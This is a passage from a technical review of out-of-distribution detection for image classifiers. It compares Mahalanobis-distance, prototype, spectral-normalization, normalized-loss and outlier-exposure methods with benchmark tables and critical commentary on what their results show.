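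A mismatch between training and detector can remove the benefit altogether. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss and averaged its FPR95 over five OpenOOD datasets, two near-OOD and three far-OOD.

| Detector on the contrastive ResNet-50 | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MD | 95.5% |
| MD after L2 normalization | 44.5% |
| RMD | 90.2% |
| RMD after L2 normalization | 63.7% |
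| Nearest neighbour | 47.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.0% |

Plain MD did slightly worse than random scores. A contrastive loss on unit-length vectors controls only the direction of the features, but MD also uses their norm. SSD+ and CIDER therefore divide each feature vector by its norm at test time. Anyone who downloads such a network and fits a standard Mahalanobis detector without this step could wrongly conclude that contrastive features are unsuitable.

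The matched version's FPR95 is only 5 points better than that of plain MD on an ordinary ResNet-50, which was 49.5% on the same sets. The two networks were also trained with different recipes, so the difference can't confidently be credited to the contrastive loss.

### Several centres per class

A single centre describes a class only crudely when its images are very different. A "bus" may be a red double-decker seen from the front or a yellow school bus seen from the side. PALM, a 2024 method, therefore gives each class a fixed number of prototypes (six in the comparison below), and an image only has to lie near some of them.

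In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in giving every class the same number of prototypes. When they trained PALM on CIFAR-100, 55 of its 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class. The overlapping prototypes belonged to similar classes, such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip.

Their own method, APEX, works in three stages:

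1. Before training, extract features of the training images with DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. For each class, fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components, and choose the number with the best balance between fit and complexity.
2. Train the network with that many prototypes per class. One loss term pulls images towards the prototypes of their class. Another pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.
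3. At test time, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and divide it by 1 + 0.5q, where q is higher for classes with tight, well-separated prototypes. The smallest result is the score.

The prototypes shape the features during training, but the detector still uses one mean per class and one shared covariance. It uses the features from before a small extra network maps them onto the sphere, so the loss shapes those features only indirectly.

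The next table compares the mean FPR95 that Peng and colleagues reported for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The far-OOD sets are the five that Ming and colleagues used.

| Method | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 83.57% | 87.24% |
| SSD+ (2021) | 67.16% | 82.23% |
| CIDER (2022) | 46.97% | 77.88% |
| PALM (2024) | 33.41% | 66.48% |
| Adaptive prototypes with plain MD (2026) | 30.10% | 63.87% |
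| APEX, with the adjusted distance (2026) | 29.32% | 63.33% |

Detection has improved much faster on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. APEX still accepts almost two-thirds of the near-OOD images. Across the far-OOD datasets, its acceptance rate ranges from 3% on SVHN to 64% on Places365, so unfamiliar scenes remain a problem even though they count as far-OOD.

PALM's large lead over CIDER is partly due to the detector. The CIDER figure matches CIDER's result with a nearest-neighbour detector, whereas its result with MD was about 44%. The remaining 11-point gap could come from PALM's extra prototypes or from other differences between the training methods.

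The case for adapting the number of prototypes is weaker than Peng and colleagues suggest. As a control, they assigned the chosen numbers to the wrong classes at random. FPR95 rose only from 30.10% to 30.81%, which is less than the first figure's standard deviation of 1.29 points. Using varied numbers may help, but this result does not show that each class needs a particular number. The collisions did disappear under the paper's definition, a cosine distance below 0.01, but the closest prototypes from different classes were still only 0.013 apart, or about 9°.

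Their adjusted distance had little effect either. It lowered FPR95 by 0.8 points on their own network. On CIDER it gained 3.6 points, but this included the change from a nearest-neighbour score to a form of MD. Ming and colleagues had already gained 2.5 points on CIDER by using plain MD.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the methods' results were closer together. With a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and four out-of-distribution sets of scenes, textures and plants, mean FPR95 was 37.5% for CIDER, 33.9% for PALM and 32.4% for APEX. The comparison includes a 2025 method with several diversified prototypes per class, which reached 35.9% on the CIFAR-100 far-OOD sets. *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents another method in this family, which the comparison leaves out.

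### Can classes be too compact?

To make a class compact, a network has to discard the differences between its members. If it maps every truck to nearly the same point, it has presumably discarded colour, viewpoint and many details of shape. Some of those details could be what distinguishes a truck from an unfamiliar vehicle. The network would then map the unfamiliar vehicle close to the trucks, which is a case of feature collapse.

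MD divides by the spread of the training features, so compact classes help only if training images move towards their class means proportionally more than unfamiliar images do. Suppose the covariance is the identity matrix and an OOD input lies 10 units from the nearest class mean, giving an MD of 100. Training then halves the spread of every class. If the OOD input stays where it is, its MD rises to 400. If its deviation from the mean also halves, its MD is still 100.

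This objection applies most to the fixed-centre loss, because it suppresses variation in every direction. Removing variation in the low-variance directions might also remove the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi used to detect images of house numbers. But it might strengthen that signal if familiar images lost their variation and images of house numbers kept theirs.

Macêdo and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether extra compactness helps, by adding a centre loss to both ordinary and IsoMax training. Across two architectures and three training sets, mean FPR95 fell in eight of the 12 comparisons, rose in three and did not change in one. The largest improvement was about 8 points, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy. The worst result was for a ResNet trained on SVHN with IsoMax, whose FPR95 rose from 7.6% to 17.8%. They had chosen the weight of the centre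 loss using OOD images, which should have favoured the centre loss.

The prototype results offer some support for the objection, because PALM allows more variety within a class than CIDER and does better on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. CIDER's own measurements are some evidence against it, because its classes were slightly tighter than an ordinary network's and its near-OOD separability was more than four times as high. However, CIDER's classes were also spaced more widely, which could explain the higher separability even if compactness doesn't help.

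A decisive experiment would hold the angles between prototypes fixed, vary only how tightly each class is grouped, and report near-OOD and far-OOD errors separately. If the objection is right, near-OOD detection should get worse first as the classes tighten, because near-OOD images differ from the training classes mainly in details that tightly grouped features omit.

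## Can training keep distant inputs distant in feature space?

Compact classes do not help if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto them, a failure called feature collapse. One group of methods tries to prevent this by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. Other methods control the length of the features or logits during training. Both approaches have improved detection on small images, but much of the first group's gain seems to come from the architecture and the detector rather than from limiting the change in distance.

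### A limit on shrinking and stretching

Let h(x) be the features of input x. A network is bi-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂.

The left side rules out feature collapse. If L₁ is 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features at least 5 apart. The right side stops small input changes, such as noise, from moving the features far. Without it, a network could satisfy the left side by magnifying every difference between inputs, including meaningless ones.

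The usual way to aim for this property is spectral normalization. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) apply it after every training step in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which can stretch a vector by at most a factor of W's largest singular value.

1. Estimate the largest singular value, λ̂, by power iteration. This means multiplying a vector by W and then by Wᵀ, and rescaling it to unit length. With repetition, the vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most.
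2. If λ̂ exceeds a chosen limit c, replace W with (c/λ̂)W. Otherwise leave W unchanged.
3. Continue with the next batch.

If λ̂ is 6 and c is 3, for example, step 2 halves all the layer's weights.

This only limits how much a layer can stretch distances. A layer whose weights are all zero passes the check, yet sends every input to the same point. Residual connections provide the lower limit by adding a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor α, it can cancel at most a share α of the difference between two inputs. The distance after the block is then between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance before it.

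These factors multiply from block to block. The table gives the limits for 12 residual blocks.

| α | Smallest possible distance ratio (L₁) | Largest possible distance ratio (L₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | about 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

A small α preserves distances well but lets each block change its input only slightly. With a larger α, the lower limit on distances in feature space is still positive but too small to guarantee that distant inputs stay far apart.

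### What the guarantee leaves out

Networks used in practice lack even this guarantee. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no function with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image to 512 features, so any image can be changed slightly in at least 2,560 independent directions with practically no effect on the features. By taking many small steps in such directions, Smith and colleagues can construct two very different images with nearly the same features.

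The limit c is also usually too loose, because most work in this area sets it above 1 to get better results. With c = 3 and two convolutions in a block, g could stretch distances ninefold, and the lower limit no longer holds. Batch normalization can stretch distances further. SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, does not constrain batch normalization, but *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends spectral normalization to cover it.

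Smith and colleagues prove a weaker result for convolutional residual networks. When such a network reduces an image's resolution, it loses fine detail but can keep coarse patterns. If g shrinks distances and two images differ mainly in coarse patterns at every stage, the network must keep their blurred versions some distance apart. The paper's experiments suggest that this roughly holds even when those conditions are not met. The result is more relevant to plain-colour images than to fine pixel noise, which differs from a photograph largely in the detail.

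Even if the feature space preserved pixel distances perfectly, a detector might not flag a plain grey image. In any dataset, the average squared distance between two random images is exactly twice the average squared distance between a random image and the mean image. For varied photographs, the mean image is a greyish blur with nothing recognisable in it, yet a training photograph is typically closer to this blur than to another training photograph.

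Liu and colleagues argue that the two limits together usually make a network preserve meaningful distances instead of raw pixel distances. But the constraint performed poorly in tests by Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021). In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, they suspect this is because it depends on pixel distance, which means little for images.

### SNGP

SNGP combines spectral normalization with an approximate Gaussian process, which replaces the ordinary last layer and whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. The two are meant to work together, since measuring distance in the output layer is useful only if the features preserve distances between inputs.

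Results on a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 support this. Liu and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, for which 100% is perfect. At detecting SVHN images, an ordinary network scored 88.2%, spectral normalization alone 87.9% and the Gaussian process alone 87.6%, but the combination scored 92.3%. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 instead, each part alone gave most of the improvement. The combination hardly changed accuracy, and it took 6.3 milliseconds to process an image, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38 for an ensemble of ten networks.

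### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layer was necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax and adds a detector much like MD:

1. Build a residual network with two small changes that preserve more information. Where a shortcut reduces the resolution, it averages neighbouring pixels instead of keeping one in four. The activation function keeps 1% of each negative value instead of replacing it with zero.
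2. Train the network with cross-entropy and spectral normalization.
3. Run the training images through the network once, and fit a Gaussian to each class with its own mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ.
4. Score a new input by its total density under all the classes, q(z) = ∑ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ), where N is the Gaussian density and πₖ is the class's share of the data.
5. Reject the input if q(z) is low. Otherwise use the entropy of the softmax probabilities to judge whether the input is ambiguous between known classes.

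Separate covariances allow some classes to spread more widely than others, which MD's shared covariance cannot do. The scores in steps 4 and 5 also distinguish ambiguous inputs from those unlike the training data. For a digit classifier, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous but resembles the training data, whereas a picture of a shoe does not resemble it.

The table gives AUROCs for a wide ResNet, averaged over 25 runs for each method.

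| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 85.7% | 78.9% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 83.1% |
| Five-network ensemble, entropy | 97.7% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 83.0% |

DDU beat SNGP in all four tests and roughly matched or beat the ensemble in three, using one network instead of the ensemble's five. It also matched an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 96.0%. After training on CIFAR-10, SNGP detected SVHN images no better than softmax entropy did, although Liu and colleagues had found a large gain. The two groups used different scores and measures, so SNGP's benefit evidently depends on how it is scored.

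Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O. With a ResNet-50, DDU's AUROC was 71.3%, compared with 51.4% for softmax entropy and 62.4% for the better score from a three-network ensemble. With a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU reached only 54.3%, below the ensemble's 60.6%. About a fifth of ImageNet-O's images belong to a training class, so these figures probably understate how well the detectors work.

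Separate covariances were better than a shared one in every comparison except those with SVHN as the OOD set. SVHN is the main far-OOD set in these tests, so separate covariances mostly helped on images that are harder to detect as OOD.

### Does the constraint cause the gain?

DDU differs from an ordinary classifier in both its training and its score. An appendix to the first version of the paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), separates the effects of the two. All the AUROCs below use the Gaussian density as the score.

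| Network | Spectral normalization | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | no | 96.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet | yes | 97.9% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 83.1% |
| VGG-16 | no | 89.3% | 86.6% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| VGG-16 | yes | 89.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% | 74.1% |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the density score accounts for about half of DDU's gain over softmax entropy, and spectral normalization accounts for the other half. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the density score accounts for all of the gain. Spectral normalization makes a large difference, 5 points, only for CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet.

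Mukhoti and colleagues infer from the gap between the two networks that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization. This is plausible, but the wide ResNet also classified CIFAR-10 more accurately (96.0% against 93.6%), which may explain some of the gap.

In most later tests, the constraint added little. For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports an AUROC on SVHN of 94.5% without spectral normalization and 94.1% with it. On textures, the AUROC was 90.4% without it and 90.2% with it.

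In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. They used two other uncertainty methods, one based on feature density and one on a Gaussian process. Combining residual connections with spectral normalization reduced feature collapse, but they attribute most of the reduction to the residual connections. The combination improved OOD detection on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on medical images of tissue.

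They also found that, after training on plain digits, networks with the full constraint did worse at classifying coloured digits. Colour is useless for recognising a digit, but a network that has to preserve distances cannot easily discard it. The constraint therefore keeps some information that a detector needs but that makes a classifier less robust.

Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint and found no strong relation to OOD detection. They used small fully connected networks on images of digits and clothing, so this is limited evidence about large residual networks. They also found that DDU's density predicted classification errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images less well than softmax entropy did, with an AUROC of 67% compared with 78%. Low density is therefore a poor guide to whether the classifier is wrong about a familiar object, and DDU uses the softmax for that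 task.

Spectral normalization may impose the constraint too loosely. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network whose two limits can be set directly. Trained on clothing images, the network detected digits and letters as out-of-distribution better than an earlier method that only penalised violations. Nobody appears to have shown the same on large colour photographs.

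### Training without the length

A network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by lengthening its logit vector, even after it classifies the input correctly. In the earlier example of a brick wall, the logits 4, 1 and 0 gave "cat" a probability of 94%. If the image really were a cat, doubling all three logits would raise the probability to 99.7% and cut the loss from 0.066 to 0.003, without changing the predicted class. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) identifies this as a cause of overconfidence. Its method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length and a fixed constant before computing the loss, so the loss depends only on their direction.

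In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) normalized the features instead. According to Müller and Hein, normalizing in both training and testing improved results on the benchmark that Mukhoti and colleagues used for DDU. Haas and colleagues suggest that training with normalized features causes earlier neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to their mean and the class means spread out evenly.

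The link is plausible because a network with features of fixed length cannot lower its loss by lengthening them, so training should do more to turn them towards the right class. However, the network can still lower its loss by enlarging the weights of the last layer, and early neural collapse may accompany better detection without causing it.

### Why the raw norm can still be a signal

Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, normalize during training but use the discarded length at test time. Each logit is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector f and the class's weight vector, divided by a constant T:

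logitₖ = f·wₖ / (T‖f‖‖wₖ‖)

Noh and colleagues set T to 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Without it, the logits would lie between −1 and 1, and with ten classes, the probability of the correct class could not exceed 45%.

In an ordinary network, the feature norm partly reflects the pressure to make correct answers more confident. The cosine loss removes this pressure because multiplying f by any positive number leaves the loss unchanged. The norm can then reflect other things, such as how strongly an image activates the patterns the network has learned.

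Training images might also end up with longer features for a geometric reason. Since the loss does not depend on the length of f, its gradient with respect to f is perpendicular to f. A perpendicular step always lengthens a vector slightly. For example, a vector of length 10 moved sideways by 1 has length 10.05. This is only a rough argument, because training changes the features indirectly, through the weights.

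Noh and colleagues argue instead that the norm is proportional to the probability that an input is in-distribution. They write the cosine and a conditional probability as fractions and match the denominators. But proportional fractions need not have proportional denominators, so their claim is a conjecture.

Noh and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary loss, the feature norms of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlapped heavily, but with the cosine loss they overlapped very little. In blends of images from the two datasets, the average norm fell as the share of SVHN increased.

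Their detector divides the norm by Mahalanobis distances from several blocks of the network:

S(x) = ‖f‖ / ∏ D_B(x)

D_B is the distance to the nearest class mean at block B. For the last block, the method normalizes the features first, because plain Mahalanobis distance separated in-distribution and OOD images poorly there. The method multiplies the block distances together, so they need no weights, since scaling one distance by a constant does not change the ranking. It therefore avoids the tuning on OOD images that the 2018 Mahalanobis detector required. With a DenseNet, it beat ODIN in every test and the 2018 detector in most. But several of the OOD sets were resized images, which may inflate these results.

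Müller and Hein mention two 2024 methods that also train with normalized features but score inputs by the raw norm alone. Müller and Hein also found that OOD photographs often have larger norms than ID images in publicly available ImageNet networks. The norm could still be useful in networks trained with normalized features, but this finding is a reason to test the idea at ImageNet scale before relying on it.

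### How the two approaches compare

The two approaches' best far-OOD results on CIFAR-10 are close. DDU reached an AUROC of 97.9% on SVHN, and Zhang and colleagues measured a far-OOD average of 96.7% for LogitNorm, though the networks and test sets differ. Neither approach seems to reduce accuracy much on ordinary test images. Noh and colleagues report no drop in accuracy from the cosine loss, and DDU was as accurate as an ordinary network.

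Normalizing features or logits is simpler than spectral normalization and takes less computation. It needs one division per image and works with almost any classifier. Spectral normalization has to estimate a singular value for every constrained layer at every training step, and it depends on residual connections to limit how much the network can shrink distances between inputs.

DDU's separate covariance for each class is a larger obstacle at scale. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so 1,000 ImageNet classes require about 4.2 billion covariance entries, or 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Each class also has only about 1,200 training images, fewer than the number of features, so its covariance can't be inverted without some correction. Müller and Hein note that Gaussian mixtures have not yet worked as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale.

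DDU has ImageNet results, but only on ImageNet-O. The other figures come from smaller tests, on CIFAR for SNGP and LogitNorm, and on CIFAR and SVHN for the cosine loss.

The approaches may also handle plain grey or black images differently. Preserving pixel distances gives little reason to expect a grey image to land far from the training features. A score that rises with the feature norm would make an image with short features more likely to be rejected, whereas plain MD often accepts an image because its features are short. This still needs to be tested on blank images, since the cosine-loss experiments used photographs and house numbers.

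## Does training on examples of unfamiliar inputs help?

Training a network on examples of inputs to reject can greatly reduce far-OOD errors, but the gain depends on how well the examples represent the inputs that arrive later. The methods in the last two sections mostly use ID images alone and rely on the features to distinguish all other inputs from them. Here, the network also trains on outliers, which can be generated images, photographs from another dataset, unlabelled images from a deployed system or artificial feature vectors. Nearly all the evidence concerns scores based on the classifier's output, so it is only indirect evidence about Mahalanobis detectors.

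### Making the classifier unsure about outliers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed the confidence loss. For an ID image x of class y and an outlier x′, it is

L = −log P(y | x) + β KL(U ‖ P(· | x′)).

U gives every class the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from U, and is zero only if they are equal. For the brick wall with logits 4, 1 and 0, the divergence is 1.30.

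Lee and colleagues argue that outliers close to the training data are the most useful. In a two-dimensional example, 100 outliers scattered over a large square left the classifier overconfident near the training classes. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square around the classes, the classifier had low confidence everywhere outside the classes, even beyond the smaller square.

To get such outliers for images, Lee and colleagues train a generator alongside the classifier. One part of the generator's loss favours images that resemble the training data, and another favours images for which the classifier's predictions are ambiguous, so the generated images should lie near the edge of the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this lowered the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability on LSUN scenes from 86.0% to 60.9%. However, they tuned their settings on images from each OOD dataset.

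Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images instead. Their loss for an outlier is the cross-entropy between U and the classifier's probabilities:

L_OE = −(1/K) ∑ log P(k | x′)

This equals the KL term plus the constant log K, so the two losses train the network in the same way. The methods differ in where they get their outliers. For classifiers of CIFAR images, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web pictures, after removing the CIFAR images. They gave L_OE a weight of 0.5 and fine-tuned each trained classifier for ten epochs.

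The table shows the AUROC of maximum softmax probability before and after outlier exposure. Places69 contains 69 kinds of scene not in Places365.

| Training data | OOD set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures (far) | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures (far) | 73.8% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 71.4% | 86.9% |
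| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | Places69 (near) | 61.5% | 63.1% |

Far-OOD detection improved a lot in these tests, but near-OOD detection improved clearly only for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 error rate rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, but training from scratch with outliers lowered it to 4.26%.

### The energy loss with two margins

L_OE depends only on differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, train the overall level of the logits instead. The energy E(x) is minus the energy score, so it should be low for ID images and high for outliers. The added loss is

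L_energy = max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))².

The loss penalizes an ID image if its energy is above m_in and an outlier if its energy is below m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, and the loss had a weight of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues give the energies of one CIFAR-10 image and one image of a house number before this training. The softmax confidence was nearly the same for both, at 1.0 and 0.99. If the house number were used as a training outlier, the penalties would be as follows.

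| Image | Energy | Target | Distance from target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | −11.19 | −23 or lower | 11.81 | 139.5 |
| House number | −7.11 | −5 or higher | 2.11 | 4.45 |

The gradient of a squared penalty is proportional to the distance from the target, so the gradient for the familiar CIFAR-10 image is 5.6 times as large. For this pair, training would mostly raise that image's logits. Once both images reach their targets, their energies differ by at least 18 and the penalty is zero.

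The 2020 results below are mean FPR95 over six far-OOD sets, for a wide ResNet. The outliers again came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.04% | 80.41% |
| Energy score | 33.01% | 73.60% |
| MD, without outlier training | 37.08% | 54.04% |
| Softmax after outlier exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% |
| Energy score after energy training | 3.32% | 47.55% |

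For CIFAR-10, energy training nearly eliminated the errors. For CIFAR-100, the network still accepted almost half of the far-OOD images, and plain MD, which used no outliers, did better than outlier exposure. On near-OOD data, energy training raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 87% to 94%.

### Unlabelled images from a deployed system

An outlier dataset may differ from what a deployed system receives, and someone has to remove the ID images from it. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, use the system's own unlabelled inputs, a mixture of ID and OOD images. If a share π of them is OOD, the detector accepts this share of the mixture:

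(1 − π) × ID acceptance rate + π × OOD acceptance rate

If a detector keeps accepting 95% of ID images, it can accept less of the mixture only by rejecting more OOD images, so the mixture doesn't need labels showing which images are OOD. When 10% of the mixture is OOD (π = 0.1), a detector that accepts every OOD image accepts 95.5% of the mixture, and one that rejects them all accepts 85.5%.

Their method, WOODS, therefore trains the network to reject as much of the mixture as possible, within two limits. It may reject at most 5% of the labelled ID images, and its classification loss may be at most twice that of the original network. In practice, a smooth function of the energy replaces the count of rejected images, and training increases the weight of any limit the network exceeds.

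On CIFAR-100 with π = 0.1, and with outliers from the same dataset as the test images, WOODS had a mean FPR95 of 11.5%. Outlier exposure on the same mixture had 18.9%, and its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 71.7%, because it treats the ID images in the mixture as outliers. The accuracy of WOODS was 74.8%. Some other methods first use clustering to pick out the ID images, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

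### Virtual outliers from the class Gaussians

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, need no outlier images at all. They create artificial feature vectors with the same Gaussian model as MD:

1. Keep the recent feature vectors of each class, and compute the class means and shared covariance from them.
2. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian, and keep the one with the lowest density as a virtual outlier v.
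3. Pass v through the last layer to get its energy.
4. Train the network to separate virtual outliers from ID images by their energy, using the loss −log σ(φ(E(v))) − log σ(−φ(E(x))).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and φ is a small network trained along with the classifier.

Virtual outliers are only mildly extreme. With 512 Gaussian features, ordinary vectors have an average Mahalanobis distance of 512, and the least likely of 10,000 has a distance of about 640. After taking square roots, that vector is only about 12% further from the class mean than usual. The method also provides no examples unusually close to a class mean, although MD sometimes accepts blank images because their features have such small distances. If real features have heavier tails than a Gaussian, some ID images will lie further out than the virtual outliers.

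For a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, training with virtual outliers lowered the energy score's mean FPR95 across six test sets from 33.0% to 24.9%. Liu and colleagues reached 3.3% on the same test sets with real outliers. Du and colleagues also tested networks that locate and label objects in a picture. With networks trained on the PASCAL VOC dataset, MD accepted 96.5% of unfamiliar objects from the COCO dataset, compared with 56.9% for the energy score and 47.5% for their method.

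In the same test, the AUROC was 83.7% for the ordinary energy score, 86.0% with plain Gaussian noise as outliers and 88.7% with virtual outliers. Gaussian noise, which requires no model of the classes, therefore achieved almost half of the gain. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a later method of this kind and still describes finding diverse and representative outliers as a key challenge.

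### Does the network learn novelty or only the chosen outliers?

The main objection is that no outlier set can cover every input a network might receive, so the network may learn to detect only the kinds of outliers in its training set. The clearest example is an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the confidence loss, using house numbers as the only outliers, and measured the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability.

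| OOD set | Ordinary training | House numbers as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, seen in training | 86.3% | 0.2% |
| TinyImageNet, unseen | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| LSUN, unseen | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian noise, unseen | 97.2% | 96.7% |

The network learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at rejecting unfamiliar objects and scenes. In the reverse pairing, a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers did much better, rejecting practically all the images in the three unseen sets.

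Hendrycks and colleagues reply that training on outliers transfers to new kinds of input if the outliers are realistic and diverse. A classifier of house numbers trained with web photographs as outliers also became better at detecting icons and emojis, and its AUROC rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. Diversity mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved markedly when the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers rose from 10 to 30, but hardly improved beyond that. Noisy copies of training images did not work as outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern.

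The table shows how far this transfer goes in tests by Katz-Samuels and colleagues. It gives FPR95 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with outliers making up 10% of the unlabelled images.

| OOD set | Energy score, no outliers | WOODS, random web images | WOODS, images from the test dataset | MD, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.8% | 71.7% | 0.5% | 57.5% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 61.4% | 17.9% | 39.4% |
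| Places365 | 80.6% | 64.2% | 37.9% | 88.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.3% | 15.0% | 0.9% | 91.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 79.5% | 59.3% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 54.3% | 11.5% | 59.6% |

Training on random web images helped on every set, so the network learned something more general than how to recognise the outliers it was trained on. But the average reduction was only about 30% of that from matching outliers. Plain MD did better than WOODS with random images on three of the five sets, although resizing artifacts may explain one of these results.

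Training outliers transfer better to other kinds of OOD input when they are not mixed with in-distribution images. When all the additional images were random web images, ordinary outlier exposure had a mean FPR95 of 45.0%, slightly better than the 46.6% of WOODS. The advantage of WOODS is therefore in handling mixed data, and it is largest when the kinds of OOD input seen in training also appear after deployment.

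Training on unfamiliar inputs does not reliably improve detection of very distant ones. Outlier exposure with web photographs raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier on random pixel noise from 79.9% to 99.8%. For a TinyImageNet classifier exposed to photographs from a larger ImageNet collection, the AUROC on the same type of noise rose only from 62.0% to 65.1%. More recently, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection on most OOD sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. They also found that it significantly reduced accuracy on both ordinary test images and altered images of known classes.

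*BootOOD* (2025) argues that, for near-OOD inputs, even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions between the known classes. The weak results on CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar scenes in the 2018 tests support this.

Unfamiliar inputs remain difficult to detect among larger photographs, even after training on outliers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used 800 others as outliers. Outlier exposure had a mean FPR95 of 69.2% and an AUROC of 85.8%. The paper's own variant lowered FPR95 to 63.6%, but it also lowered AUROC to 80.8%.

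Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to learn more from each outlier by penalising steep changes in the energy around correctly scored images, so that similar images get similar scores. They also group the outliers by their features and train on examples from every group. They report a 4% improvement in FPR95 on ImageNet over earlier methods. The smoothing may extend what the detector learns from an outlier to similar images, but it gives little reason to expect transfer to a completely different kind of image.

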